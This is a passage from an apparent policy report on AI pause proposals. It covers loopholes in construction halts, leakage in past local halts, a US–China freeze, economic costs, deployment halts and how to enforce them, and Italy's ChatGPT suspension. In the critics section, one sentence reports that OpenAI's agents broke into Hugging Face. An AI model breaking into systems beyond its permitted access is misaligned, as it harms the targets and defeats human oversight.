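Work on the site continued after the vote (Knobel 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*). Residents have asked to join the case because they suspect that the city, though the defendant, wants the same result as Prologis (Nissley 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*). A treaty could face the same problem if a government signed a halt and then made little effort to defend it against its own builders.

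Drafters have to pick a cut-off for projects already planned or under way, and existing rules and bills differ on where to put it. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre in November under the old rules because the developers had applied before the city changed them. New York stops any project whose state application was incomplete on the day of the order. The Senate bill is the strictest, since no construction could "commence or proceed", which would leave half-finished buildings around the country. The looser the cut-off, the more builders gain by rushing to start before it. If negotiators spent a year discussing a treaty that exempted any site with foundations, developers would probably lay foundations at many sites before it took effect.

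Old buildings cause more trouble. By its own account, xAI needed only 122 days to fit 100,000 Nvidia chips into a disused appliance factory in Memphis. A ban on new buildings would not have stopped it. Owners can also replace the chips in a working data centre. If the owner of a 150-megawatt site swapped its 100,000 H100s for newer chips like those at Colossus 2, which provide about 1,180 H100-equivalents for each megawatt by Epoch AI's figures, the site would have

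150 × 1,180 ≈ 177,000 H100-equivalents

or 77% more computing with no new building and no more power. The owner might have to replace the cooling system, but that work would mostly happen indoors. The Senate bill tries to prevent this by banning upgrades, without defining the word. If a chip fails and the manufacturer sells only a faster model, a court might have to decide whether replacing it is a repair or an upgrade.

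The rule may also mistakenly cover a data centre that does no AI work. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", another term it leaves undefined. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid cooling. Two servers with eight H100s each would draw about 20 kilowatts, while a rack of ordinary office servers usually draws much less. A bank could therefore build a conventional 30-megawatt data centre. But El Capitan, the US government's supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and uses liquid cooling, so a new machine like it would legally be an AI data centre even if it never ran a language model.

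New York avoids the question by counting only megawatts. Megawatts are easy to check, but the state's research exemption includes Empire AI, a consortium that supplies universities with computing for AI, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The threshold is also high for anyone worried about frontier training. A 49-megawatt site, which would fall below it, would have about 58,000 H100-equivalents if it used chips like those in Colossus 2. That is enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in around 50 days. A developer could also build several such sites and connect them. The federal bill partly addresses this by counting adjoining or connected sites under common ownership as one.

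### Watching a building site

A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build. The builder has to buy land, order transformers, hire hundreds of workers and arrange a power supply, and the building is visible from above throughout. Inspectors therefore get many chances to notice it. Suppose that an analyst checks a satellite picture of each region once a month and has a 20% chance of spotting a particular site in any one picture. The chance of spotting it during an 18-month project is

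1 − 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.98

If an inspector had the same monthly odds of noticing a training run, the chance of catching one that lasted a month would be 20%. The calculation for building sites overstates the analyst's chances in one respect, because it treats each picture as independent, and a site that looks like a warehouse in March will probably still look like one in April. If a builder moves as fast as xAI did, the analyst gets only four pictures, and the chance of spotting the site is only 59%. Small sites are harder to spot, for the reasons given earlier. Even so, a government that found an illegal building after a year could usually still act before anybody trained a model in it.

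A construction halt leaves existing data centres in use. The owner of Colossus 2 could still finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within days, and building inspectors would find no violation. Better training methods would also keep increasing what a fixed set of chips could do.

A construction halt therefore slows frontier training without stopping it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a fixed supply of chips would probably also slow the search for better methods. A halt prevents additions to the stock of chips, so it achieves less if it begins after companies have built enough capacity for the models that people fear.

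### Where the building goes

The other weakness is leakage. Earlier halts in Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam give some evidence about it, although all three began before the AI boom and none was meant to slow AI.

| Place | What stopped | Where building went | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, from 2019 | Approval of new data centres | Johor, across the strait in Malaysia | The government began a small, selective programme in 2022 |
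| Dublin, from late 2021 | New grid connections | Sites already under contract, private gas supplies and other countries | A new connection policy in December 2025 |
| Amsterdam, 2019 to 2020 | New data centres in the city and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer | Other Dutch towns, to some extent | Zoning, efficiency rules and a cap on growth |

Singapore stopped approving data centres because it was short of land and power, and the existing ones already used about 7% of its electricity. It resumed cautiously, allocating about 80 megawatts among four operators in 2023 and announcing plans for at least 300 more in 2024. Data-centre capacity in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor grew from around 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 by 2024, counting sites planned or under construction.

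Leakage from Singapore's halt explains only part of Johor's growth, though people often present it as the whole cause. Singapore would hardly have approved 1,300 megawatts in those years, given how little it allowed afterwards. Johor had cheap land and power, and the demand for AI would have brought builders there anyway. The halt probably gave Johor its start and some of its early customers, but nobody knows how much of the rest would have come without it.

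The grid operator, EirGrid, stopped offering connections to new data centres in Dublin and expected the halt to last until 2028. But developers with existing contracts kept building, and half-empty sites filled up. Data centres' consumption grew rapidly during the halt, from 14% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Other developers asked for gas connections to generate their own power. The Irish regulator ended the halt early and largely accepted this solution, requiring new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand. That may be sensible for a government worried about blackouts, but an AI company with enough money could meet the requirement by buying generators.

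Amsterdam's halt lasted only a year, too short to show much about whether local halts push construction elsewhere. Microsoft and Google were already building large sites in the countryside to the north. Meta then chose the small town of Zeewolde for what would have been the country's largest data centre, but dropped the plan in 2022 after strong local and national opposition. The Dutch government responded by halting permits for the largest sites nationwide and later confined most of them to two areas. A local halt that pushes construction elsewhere can therefore lead to wider restrictions if residents there also object.

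Something similar may be happening in the United States. By August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), but developers still have plenty of other places to build. A training site can also be further from users than the cloud data centres in these three cities, because training doesn't require instant replies to users. So leakage from an AI halt would probably be easier than these examples suggest.

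An international freeze would stop builders from moving between the countries that joined it. If Singapore and Malaysia had both halted construction, Johor could not have taken Singapore's customers, though Indonesia could have. Since builders need only one willing country with enough electricity, the freeze would have to cover nearly every such country or control the chips. The federal bill would control chips by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws on AI safety, workers and data centres. Few countries, if any, would qualify, so the ban would apply to allies as well as to China, but it could not restrict chips from Huawei.

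A freeze could also apply to companies rather than locations. If Washington limited how much computing capacity the five US companies with most of the world's AI computing capacity could own or rent anywhere, they would gain nothing by moving a site to Malaysia. The limit would have to cover rented chips because other companies could still build there and might well rent capacity to the highest bidder.

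### A freeze between the United States and China

The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries agree to limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. This measure is crude but practical to check, because sites of a gigawatt or more are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. Each government could therefore check the other's total without reading any code. Inspectors would visit declared sites and account for chips and memory, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The post argues that even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay, because AI systems that improve themselves would depend heavily on adding a lot of capacity.

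The case for a construction freeze is stronger than the post suggests, for one reason: open cheating would take a long time to benefit the cheater. A government that openly broke a training halt could benefit within weeks, but one that abandoned a construction freeze would need months or years to gain much from the new buildings. The other side could start building too and would not have fallen far behind, so neither government would have to threaten sanctions or an attack to make the agreement worth keeping.

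Counting buildings would also expose fewer secrets than inspecting whole laboratories, because foreign officials would learn little that they couldn't learn from satellite images. These are good reasons for two governments that distrust each other to start with an agreement on buildings.

The objections are mostly about what the freeze would fail to limit. Megawatts are a poor measure of computing, as the refilled 150-megawatt site shows, and each new generation of chips would loosen the limit further. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with their first missile agreement. In 1972 they froze the number of launchers, which satellites could count, and then put several warheads on each missile. Negotiators could limit H100-equivalents instead, but inspectors would then have to count chips indoors, which would complicate the freeze. A limit that applied only to gigawatt sites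 would also fail to cover ten 100-megawatt sites, which together have the same power capacity as one gigawatt site.

There is also some reason to doubt the post's economic argument. It claims that the freeze would benefit every AI company, because customers are years behind what existing models can do and the companies are spending too much on capacity. That may be true of some companies, but a laboratory that is turning customers away for lack of chips would disagree. The post also gives no evidence for how far self-improving AI depends on new data centres. If most of the progress can come from better methods, the freeze might delay self-improving AI much less than the post suggests.

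China may object most to the levels at which capacity would be frozen. At the end of 2025 it had about 9% of the world's AI computing capacity, against more than 70% for the five US companies. Freezing both sides at current levels would preserve an American lead of roughly eight to one. Letting China catch up first would mean years of new construction, which the freeze is meant to prevent. Under the post's proposal, other countries could build more data centres for their own populations. This is a reasonable concession, but American and Chinese companies could rent those data centres.

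### The precedent of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty dealt with many of these problems. In the early 1920s a battleship took several years to build, in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit their total tonnage. There were no inspectors, and some navies understated the weight of individual ships, but nobody could secretly build an extra battle fleet.

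Half-built ships caused one of the hardest arguments. Japan insisted that its new battleship *Mutsu* was finished, while the Americans and British wanted it scrapped as incomplete. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States finished two more of its own and Britain built two new ones. The treaty also let navies upgrade old battleships by adding up to 3,000 tons to each, but only for protection against aircraft and submarines.

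The navies then competed in ships that the treaty limited less strictly. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built many close to the maximum size. The Americans and Japanese also completed some unfinished large hulls as aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers turned out to matter more than battleships in the next war. Under a construction freeze, companies might similarly invest in whatever the rule leaves out, such as better chips for existing data centres or methods of training across many small sites.

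The limits on battleships nevertheless held for about 14 years, longer than most supporters of an AI pause are asking for. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, partly because it resented being allowed only three tons for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. A freeze at today's levels would give China a much worse ratio.

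## What halting data-centre construction would cost

A construction halt would first stop spending on buildings, chips and power equipment, and suppliers would lose income within months. Later, AI users would have much less computing capacity than they had expected. The first loss is easier to estimate, and for the United States it is considerably smaller than the total amount spent.

### The spending that would stop

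The combined capital investment of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed what their operations bring in. Capital Economics, a research firm, forecasts $1 trillion for hyperscalers in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg count, reported that the five companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. A halt would not cancel all of that, because the total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

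Much of the money goes abroad. GDP counts what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, assumes that about 90% of the computers and 10% of the construction come from abroad. Together these figures give a rough split:

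| Part of the campus | Cost | Share from abroad | Spent in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and other IT equipment | $28 billion | 90% | $2.8 billion |
| Buildings and cooling | $11 billion | 10% | $9.9 billion |
| Extra power infrastructure | $2 billion | 10% | $1.8 billion |
| Total | $41 billion | 65% | $14.5 billion |

If the campus is never built, American suppliers lose about $14.5 billion, or 35% of its price. For the buildout as a whole, Furman assumes that only 25% of the spending stays in the United States, and he suspects the true share is lower.

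### AI's share of US growth

People who warn against a halt often quote the share of US growth that comes from AI investment. Estimates range from about zero to 92%, mostly because some economists subtract imports and others don't. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, calculated the share both ways for the bank ING. On his broadest measure, which includes photocopiers, technology investment accounts for half of recent growth. A narrower measure that subtracts imports gives 36%, which he lowers to about a third because some of the equipment is unrelated to AI. Shearing (2026), in *AI now a key driver of growth*, also arrived at about a third for Capital Economics.

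*AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, published by Apollo, an investment firm that helps finance AI computing, gives the highest recent figure for AI spending's contribution to growth. Tom's Hardware reports much lower estimates. Goldman Sachs' chief economist put the boost in 2025 at "basically zero", and the analyst Joseph Politano put it at 0.2 of the 2.2 percentage points of growth.

| Estimate | Period | AI's share of US growth | After imports? |
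|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's earlier figure | First half of 2025 | 92% | No |
| Apollo | Three quarters to autumn 2026 | 65% | Apparently not |
| Knightley, broadest | Year to mid-2026 | 50% | No |
| Knightley, preferred | Year to mid-2026 | About a third | Yes |
| Politano | 2025 | 9% | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | About zero | Yes |

Official data also suggest that AI spending adds modestly to growth once imports are subtracted. In the first quarter of 2026, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points, while net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). If the 0.73 figure doesn't already account for imports, AI's net contribution was 0.28 points, or 13% of growth. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures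 and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI investment added about as much to growth as imports subtracted.

These percentages don't measure the cost of a halt, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent the same $840 billion two years in a row, the second year's spending would add nothing to growth, but stopping it would still take away everything American suppliers earn from it.

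### From a pullback to a ban

Furman's simulation comes closer to measuring what a halt would cost. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare actual data-centre spending with spending that followed its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the excess over trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only 0.3%. Adding the rise in AI share prices, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brought the gain to 0.6% of GDP and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people.

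In the model, the end of a boom is roughly the boom in reverse, only faster. If the excess spending and the share-price gains both disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. That would slow the economy but probably not cause a recession.

A ban could cost more than that, because it would stop all spending on data centres, including what would have been spent under the old trend. Furman puts the whole buildout at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. If a quarter of that goes to American suppliers, they would lose up to $210 billion a year, or 0.6% of GDP. Lower interest rates would offset some of the loss. Furman points out that the boom arrived when the economy was already near full employment, and that high rates have held back housing and other investment.

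A fall in share prices could do more economic damage than the loss of construction. Knightley assumes that households spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. If they cut back at the same rate after a $20 trillion fall, the size McCluskey forecast for a training halt, they would spend $300 billion less, or 0.9% of a year's GDP. Foreign shareholders would bear part of the loss, and the hyperscalers' shares might rise, as most of them did in September when investors expected less building. On the other hand, the Fed's model leaves out panic among lenders, which can worsen the damage from a fall in share prices.

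Capital Economics also expects a slowdown without a recession. In November 2026 it estimated that a pullback in AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). This forecast depends on demand for AI services staying firm. If it does, developers will finish the data centres they have started even while they cancel new ones, and because construction takes a long time, the loss will be spread over several years.

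Demand would probably stay firm under a construction halt, since existing models would stay on sale and capacity would be short. But a strict halt would bar developers from finishing half-built sites. Capital Economics' forecast therefore fits a halt to new permits fairly well, but a strict halt much less well. The firm lists restrictions on data centres as a separate risk to investment. It also expects AI investment to fall in 2028 anyway, so a halt that began then would cause only part of the decline.

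Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more than the United States, because they make the equipment for data centres. S&P Global (2026) reports that manufacturing in both has outperformed the world average since late 2025, as it has in Japan, mainland China and the Netherlands. Taiwan and South Korea would therefore have good reason to ask for compensation before they joined a freeze. A freeze that included China would also slow growth there. Shearing attributes more than half of China's growth in the second quarter of 2026 to AI, directly or indirectly. Britain and the euro zone would lose little, since AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2% to their GDP over the past year.

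### What frozen capacity can still do

Suppose that without a halt the world's AI computing capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast Epoch AI estimates that AI chip sales have been growing. If a freeze stops anyone from installing more, capacity after one year is

1 / 2.5 = 40%

of what it would have been, and after two years it is 1 / 2.5² = 16%. These figures assume a complete stop to new computing, which a halt to permits alone would not achieve.

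Econofact's *Data Centers* (2026) reports the central projection from Van Nieuwerburgh's study, in which US data-centre capacity grows from 57 gigawatts in 2026 to 240 by 2032, or 27% a year. At that rate, a one-year freeze would leave 79% of the expected power capacity, and a two-year freeze 62%. The loss of computing would be larger, because new chips do more work per watt. But growth might have been slower even without a halt, because plans often slip. Bloomberg found that developers had cancelled or delayed half of their construction plans by early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* (2026).

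Meanwhile, better software would let the same chips do more. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent estimate that supports this. In the table, 1 stands for the amount of AI work that all chips could do on the day of the freeze.

| Years after the freeze | Chips, as a share of those expected | AI work with the freeze | AI work without it |
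|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 16% | 9 | 56 |
| 3 | 6% | 27 | 422 |

Users would get three times as much AI work after a year as they do now, which hardly sounds like a pause. They would still have only 40% of what they would have had, because the better software would have run on the extra chips too. Efficiency makes the shortage easier to live with but does not close the gap. With a freeze, the 7.5-fold increase expected in one year takes about 22 months, since

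3^1.83 ≈ 7.5

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the output of a frozen stock of chips rose at that rate, the chips would do 13 times as much work after a year and would take only about 16 months to deliver the growth expected in one year.

The 13-fold figure is too optimistic for this purpose. It measures prices, which also fall because of newer chips and competition between sellers, and a freeze would weaken both effects. It also holds answer quality constant, but many customers move to a bigger model as soon as they can afford one. If a shortage of chips for experiments slowed even the threefold rate to twofold, a year's expected growth would take almost three years.

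Companies could also move chips from training to serving customers. Econofact cites a Deloitte estimate that inference makes up about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026. If companies stopped training altogether, they could serve customers with about 50% more computing, roughly what five months of growth would have added. A company worried about its rivals would be reluctant to stop training unless they stopped too.

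### Higher prices for existing computing

A shortage would let the owners of existing data centres charge more. The size of the increase depends on the price elasticity of demand, as the fall in price did under a training halt. If capacity after a year were 40% of what was expected, an elasticity of 1 would make the price of computing 2.5 times what it would have been without the halt. Owners would then collect the same revenue as if they had bought all the extra chips, without paying for them. If the elasticity were 2, the price would be about 1.6 times as high and revenue 37% lower. If it were 0.5, revenue would be 2.5 times as high.

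These cases are invented. Nobody has measured such gains because no halt so far has covered enough of the AI industry. Even in the second case, owners could gain overall if they saved enough on construction. Most of the gain would go to the five US companies that own most of the world's AI computing. A government that objected to this could tax the gain.

Laboratories that rent computing power would be protected until their leases ended, but would then have to bid against other customers. A start-up that had hoped to build its own data centre would have to rent from possible competitors. Chipmakers would lose the most sales, since IT equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data-centre campus. A rule that let owners replace old chips would preserve part of the chipmakers' market. Consumers would pay less for some products. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres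 has pushed up the price of memory chips, and that this and more expensive software have raised headline inflation.

### Loans on finished and unfinished sites

Because the hyperscalers now spend more than they earn, other investors are paying for much of the construction. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a bank for central banks), describes a common arrangement in which a company created for the purpose borrows money to build or buy a data centre. The hyperscaler owns a minority stake and signs a long lease, sometimes with a guarantee. Most of the debt does not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

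Anthropic used a similar arrangement for chips. According to Chicago Booth, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company in June 2026 to borrow about $35 billion, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's payments over five years repay the lenders, who can take the chips if Anthropic stops paying, according to Epoch AI. The chipmaker Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt, so it would share any losses.

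A collapse in demand would hurt nearly all of these lenders, but a construction halt would hurt some and might help others. A lender to a working data centre might become safer, because a shortage makes the tenant keener to keep the building and raises the value of any chips the lender has to seize. A lender to an unfinished site would struggle to get repaid, because a tenant normally doesn't pay rent for a building it can't use. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a one-gigawatt campus costs about $13 billion before chips. If a halt stopped construction halfway, about $6.5 billion would sit idle, and interest at 7% would add $455 million a year. Any chips delivered early would lose value faster than the building.

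Estimates of stranded investment often count money that nobody has spent. The blog Live in the Future cites figures from the research firm Bernstein showing that moratoria, zoning disputes and ballot measures had stranded 38 gigawatts of projects by June 2026. It values the "frozen investment" at $380 billion by multiplying the whole planned capacity by a construction cost per gigawatt. Many of these sites are still only plans, and even where work has begun, as at the Prologis site in Ohio, the builder may have spent very little of the total. The owner of a cancelled plan loses the expected profit and the cost of preparing the site, but keeps the rest of the money. A halt that let builders finish sites past a certain stage would therefore avoid most of the waste, but it would also allow more capacity to be built.

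Van Nieuwerburgh warns that complicated financing makes it hard to see who would bear the losses. Chicago Booth estimates that specialist computing firms have borrowed about $35 billion directly against chips and other assets, which is small compared with the hyperscalers' annual spending. But an insurer may have lent to several data centres through different funds without realising that they all depend on the same tenant. Governments planning a halt would benefit from identifying such debts before announcing it.

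### Electricity bills, jobs and local taxes

The evidence that data centres raise electricity bills is fairly good for at least one region. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, and holds auctions in which power suppliers promise to be available when demand peaks. The New York Times attributed a $6.3 billion increase in charges to a recent auction. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reports a separate estimate by the consultancy E3 that growth in peak demand, mainly from data centres, caused about half of the rise in PJM's capacity costs. If half of the $6.3 billion came from data centres, that would be about $47 for each of the region's roughly 67 million people, though businesses would pay part of it. The article opposes moratoria and blames regulation for much of the shortage, so exaggerating the data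 centres' share would not obviously help its argument.

A halt would prevent some future increases in electricity bills but would not undo past ones. Existing data centres would keep drawing power, and half-empty ones could draw more as they filled up, as happened in Dublin. Power companies might also cancel new plants if they no longer expected data centres to buy the electricity. A halt would probably lower bills most where a new data centre was about to compete for scarce power, and hardly at all where the grid had plenty to spare.

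Builders would lose work quickly, and they have few other large projects to turn to. Furman finds that US spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13% in a year, after adjusting for costs, with factories down 22%. Small contractors' order backlogs have fallen most steeply, according to the Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America’s future*. High interest rates explain some of this decline, so other construction could revive if a halt brought rates down, but probably too late to help workers who lose their jobs early in the halt.

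Halting construction would eliminate few permanent jobs. In *The Local Economic Effects of Data Centers*, a student's draft for the American Institute for Economic Research, Hill writes that data centres bring large investments but a "thin permanent payroll". Capital Economics says technology companies have hired few workers during the boom, so they have fewer to lay off.

Local tax revenue may be the bigger loss. A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. A county with a 1% property tax would collect $82 million in the first year if it taxed everything, or $26 million if it exempted the IT equipment. If it had promised the developer ten years without property tax, it would collect nothing in that time. Revenue from equipment also shrinks quickly as chips lose value. A halt could therefore cost a county enough to fund its schools or almost nothing, depending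 on the deal it made with the developer. The loss would fall on counties hoping to attract a data centre, since those that already have one would keep their revenue.

### Critics and supporters

Opponents of moratoria are right that the costs would come immediately, while the benefits might take years to appear. *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, a Noahpinion article by the economics writer Noah Smith, warns that widespread bans would cut off the main source of US growth and damage retirement savings. The warning about savings is more convincing. Furman's results don't support the claim in the title, but a large fall in share prices could do much more harm than the lost construction.

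Schrager (2026), in *Expect more data center moratoriums*, argues that builders would respond to a ban in New York by going elsewhere, and the Washington Examiner extends the argument to China. This is a strong objection to a ban in one state, but a much weaker one to an international freeze that China has joined.

In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier object more broadly that limiting computing limits AI, and lets whoever controls building permits decide how fast AI progresses. They also argue that developers learn to make models safe by deploying them, and that the disasters forecast in 2023 never happened. The point about permits is good, since a zoning board has no particular ability to judge AI risk. But a construction halt would leave existing models in use, so developers could keep learning from them. Koopman and Frazier's confidence in May 2026 that institutions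 keep AI under control also looks premature, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months later.

Supporters of a halt can argue that the money would do some good elsewhere. By Furman's figures, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of US GDP since 2023–24, although data centres are only one possible cause. Supporters also fear that a boom financed by debt will end badly. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the buildout to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railways or any other major US infrastructure boom took. Stopping earlier would leave fewer half-built sites and bad loans if a crash is coming, but the halt would itself cause such losses if demand keeps growing.

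Smith warns about the short run, but he also offers one of the better long-run arguments for limits. Even if AI became better than people at every job, people could still find paid work as long as computing was scarce, because its owners would reserve it for the most valuable tasks. But people and data centres both need energy, and if AI became valuable enough, data-centre owners could bid up the price of power until many people could not afford heating or food. A limit on data centres would keep computing scarce and leave more energy for everybody else. That scarcity would also enrich the companies that already own data centres, so a government that wanted workers to benefit would probably have to tax those companies as well.

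Some local problems can be addressed without halting construction. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West (2026) favour holding companies accountable over stopping them from building. Requiring data centres to pay for the power stations and grid connections they need could protect other customers' bills at a much lower cost than a moratorium. This would not help people who want fewer chips because they fear what the next AI model could do.

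## Halting all AI deployment

A deployment halt restricts the release or use of trained models, whereas a halt on training or data-centre construction leaves today's models running. A deployment halt could range from a freeze on new releases to a ban on running any trained model anywhere. The table shows how five versions would affect four uses of AI.

| Rule | Email spam filter | Hospital scanner | A company's own coding agents | Open-weight model on a laptop |
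|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new public releases | Runs | Runs | Run, and can use unreleased models | Runs |
| No new models in use, even inside companies | Runs without updates | Runs without updates | Run on the current model | Runs |
| Withdraw the most capable models | Runs | Runs | Switch to a weaker model | Probably runs |
| No general-purpose models | Runs | Runs | Stop | Illegal |
| No trained model may run | Stops | Stops or goes back to older software | Stop | Illegal |

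A spam filter is usually a small model that runs on ordinary processors, and few people consider it dangerous. Email providers keep retraining their filters as spammers change their wording, so even a mild rule that halted only new deployments would require someone to decide whether each retrained filter counts as new.

Some hospital scanners use a neural network to turn raw measurements into an image, and separate software may flag a possible stroke for the radiologist. Hardly anyone would want to ban these uses, so a broad ban needs a definition of AI that excludes them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or taking actions, which seems to cover both scanners and spam filters. They concede that this may be too broad and want to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition.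 A simpler fix would be to exempt any model trained with less than, say, 10²² FLOP, which would let almost every spam filter and scanner keep running.

If a freeze forbids only public releases, a laboratory can keep its best model to itself and use it as a coding agent to help build the next one. Customers would lose access to better models while the laboratory gained a private advantage. A freeze meant to stop AI from speeding up AI research would therefore have to cover use inside companies, and inspectors would need to see which models a laboratory's own programmers were using.

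Even some very strict proposals are much less strict than the last row. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes stopping AI research for decades but would allow monitored chips to keep running existing models such as ChatGPT. In 2023, Manheim came across people who wanted to return to the time before GPT-4, which is something like the third row.

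Scher and colleagues would extend controls to inference in two cases. The first is when a model is dangerous merely to run, because limits on training then come too late. The second is when a model can do much of AI research, because it might find training methods efficient enough to get around limits on chips. Their draft doesn't set out these controls, but they expect them to be more invasive than their limits on training. A government could stop short of a complete halt by letting a dangerous model run only at monitored sites, or by forbidding agents to work on AI research. A complete halt might appeal mainly as a stopgap while officials worked out which uses were safe.

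### Checking that nothing runs

Inside a known data centre, a ban on both training and inference is easier to police than a ban on training alone, because any busy chip is a violation. If inference stays legal, inspectors have to find out what busy chips are doing, and a cheat can disguise training as inference. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?*, the post that announced Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, objects on these grounds to pauses that let inference continue. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting a building's power as the most reliable fallback.

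Inspectors could do much of the checking with an ordinary electricity meter. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts when it is busy. If it still drew 1 megawatt for lights, pumps and security with the chips off, secretly switching on 1,000 chips would add about 1.5 megawatts and more than double the reading. Switching on ten chips would add only 15 kilowatts, which an inspector might miss. Ten chips are far too few for frontier training, but many people could share them for inference. At a fifth of their peak speed, they could generate about 860,000 answers a day with the invented 100-billion-parameter model used earlier. To stop all use, inspectors would therefore have to disconnect the chips and seal the switches as well as read the meter.

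Many buildings with AI chips also contain ordinary servers that have to stay on, including those used by banks and hospitals. Scher and colleagues' draft asks governments to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated hardware, which would reduce this problem. Even so, switching chips off does little to lengthen the breakout time, because a government could expel the inspectors and switch the chips back on.

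Outside data centres, the difficulty grows enormously, because running a model takes so much less hardware than training it. If each of the 100 billion parameters takes up one byte, the invented model needs 100 gigabytes of memory, and two H100s have 160 between them. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents below which undeclared sites become hard to find. Smaller models don't need AI chips at all. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

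6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

to train, but its owner can compress it to about 5 gigabytes and run it on an ordinary laptop.

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it and use it without an internet connection. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose files are already public. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider doing so "certainly not morally desirable". Koopmanschap and Barten leave such computers out of their analysis. To enforce a ban on running models on laptops, police would have to search private devices, or governments would have to make Apple and Microsoft scan their customers' files. Scanning might not work, since an owner could alter a few of a model's parameters so that its file no longer matched any on a list of forbidden files.

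How much this gap matters depends on the danger the halt is meant to prevent. If people fear thousands of agents doing AI research around the clock, a halt in known data centres would remove most of the danger, because laptops are too slow to replace them. It would also stop companies from hosting large open-weight models for customers. A government could reasonably leave laptops alone in this case. But if people fear that a model could tell one person how to make a biological weapon, and its files are already public, a single copy is enough to do harm, and no acceptable amount of surveillance would make the ban reliable.

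### Italy without ChatGPT

Governments have twice caused a well-known AI company to withdraw a model from users who wanted to keep using it. The first case began in March 2023, after OpenAI discovered a fault that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chats. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting users object to training on their data.

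Several groups of economists used the suspension to measure what ChatGPT was worth. They compared changes in Italy with those in other European countries over the same period, so that anything affecting all the countries equally would cancel out. Three of the studies covered programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

| Study | Users | Period compared | Result when Italians lost ChatGPT |
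|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Days before and after | Software releases fell by about 50% for two working days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and after | No systematic change in experienced users' overall output; less experienced users produced more |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output fell by 6.4% |

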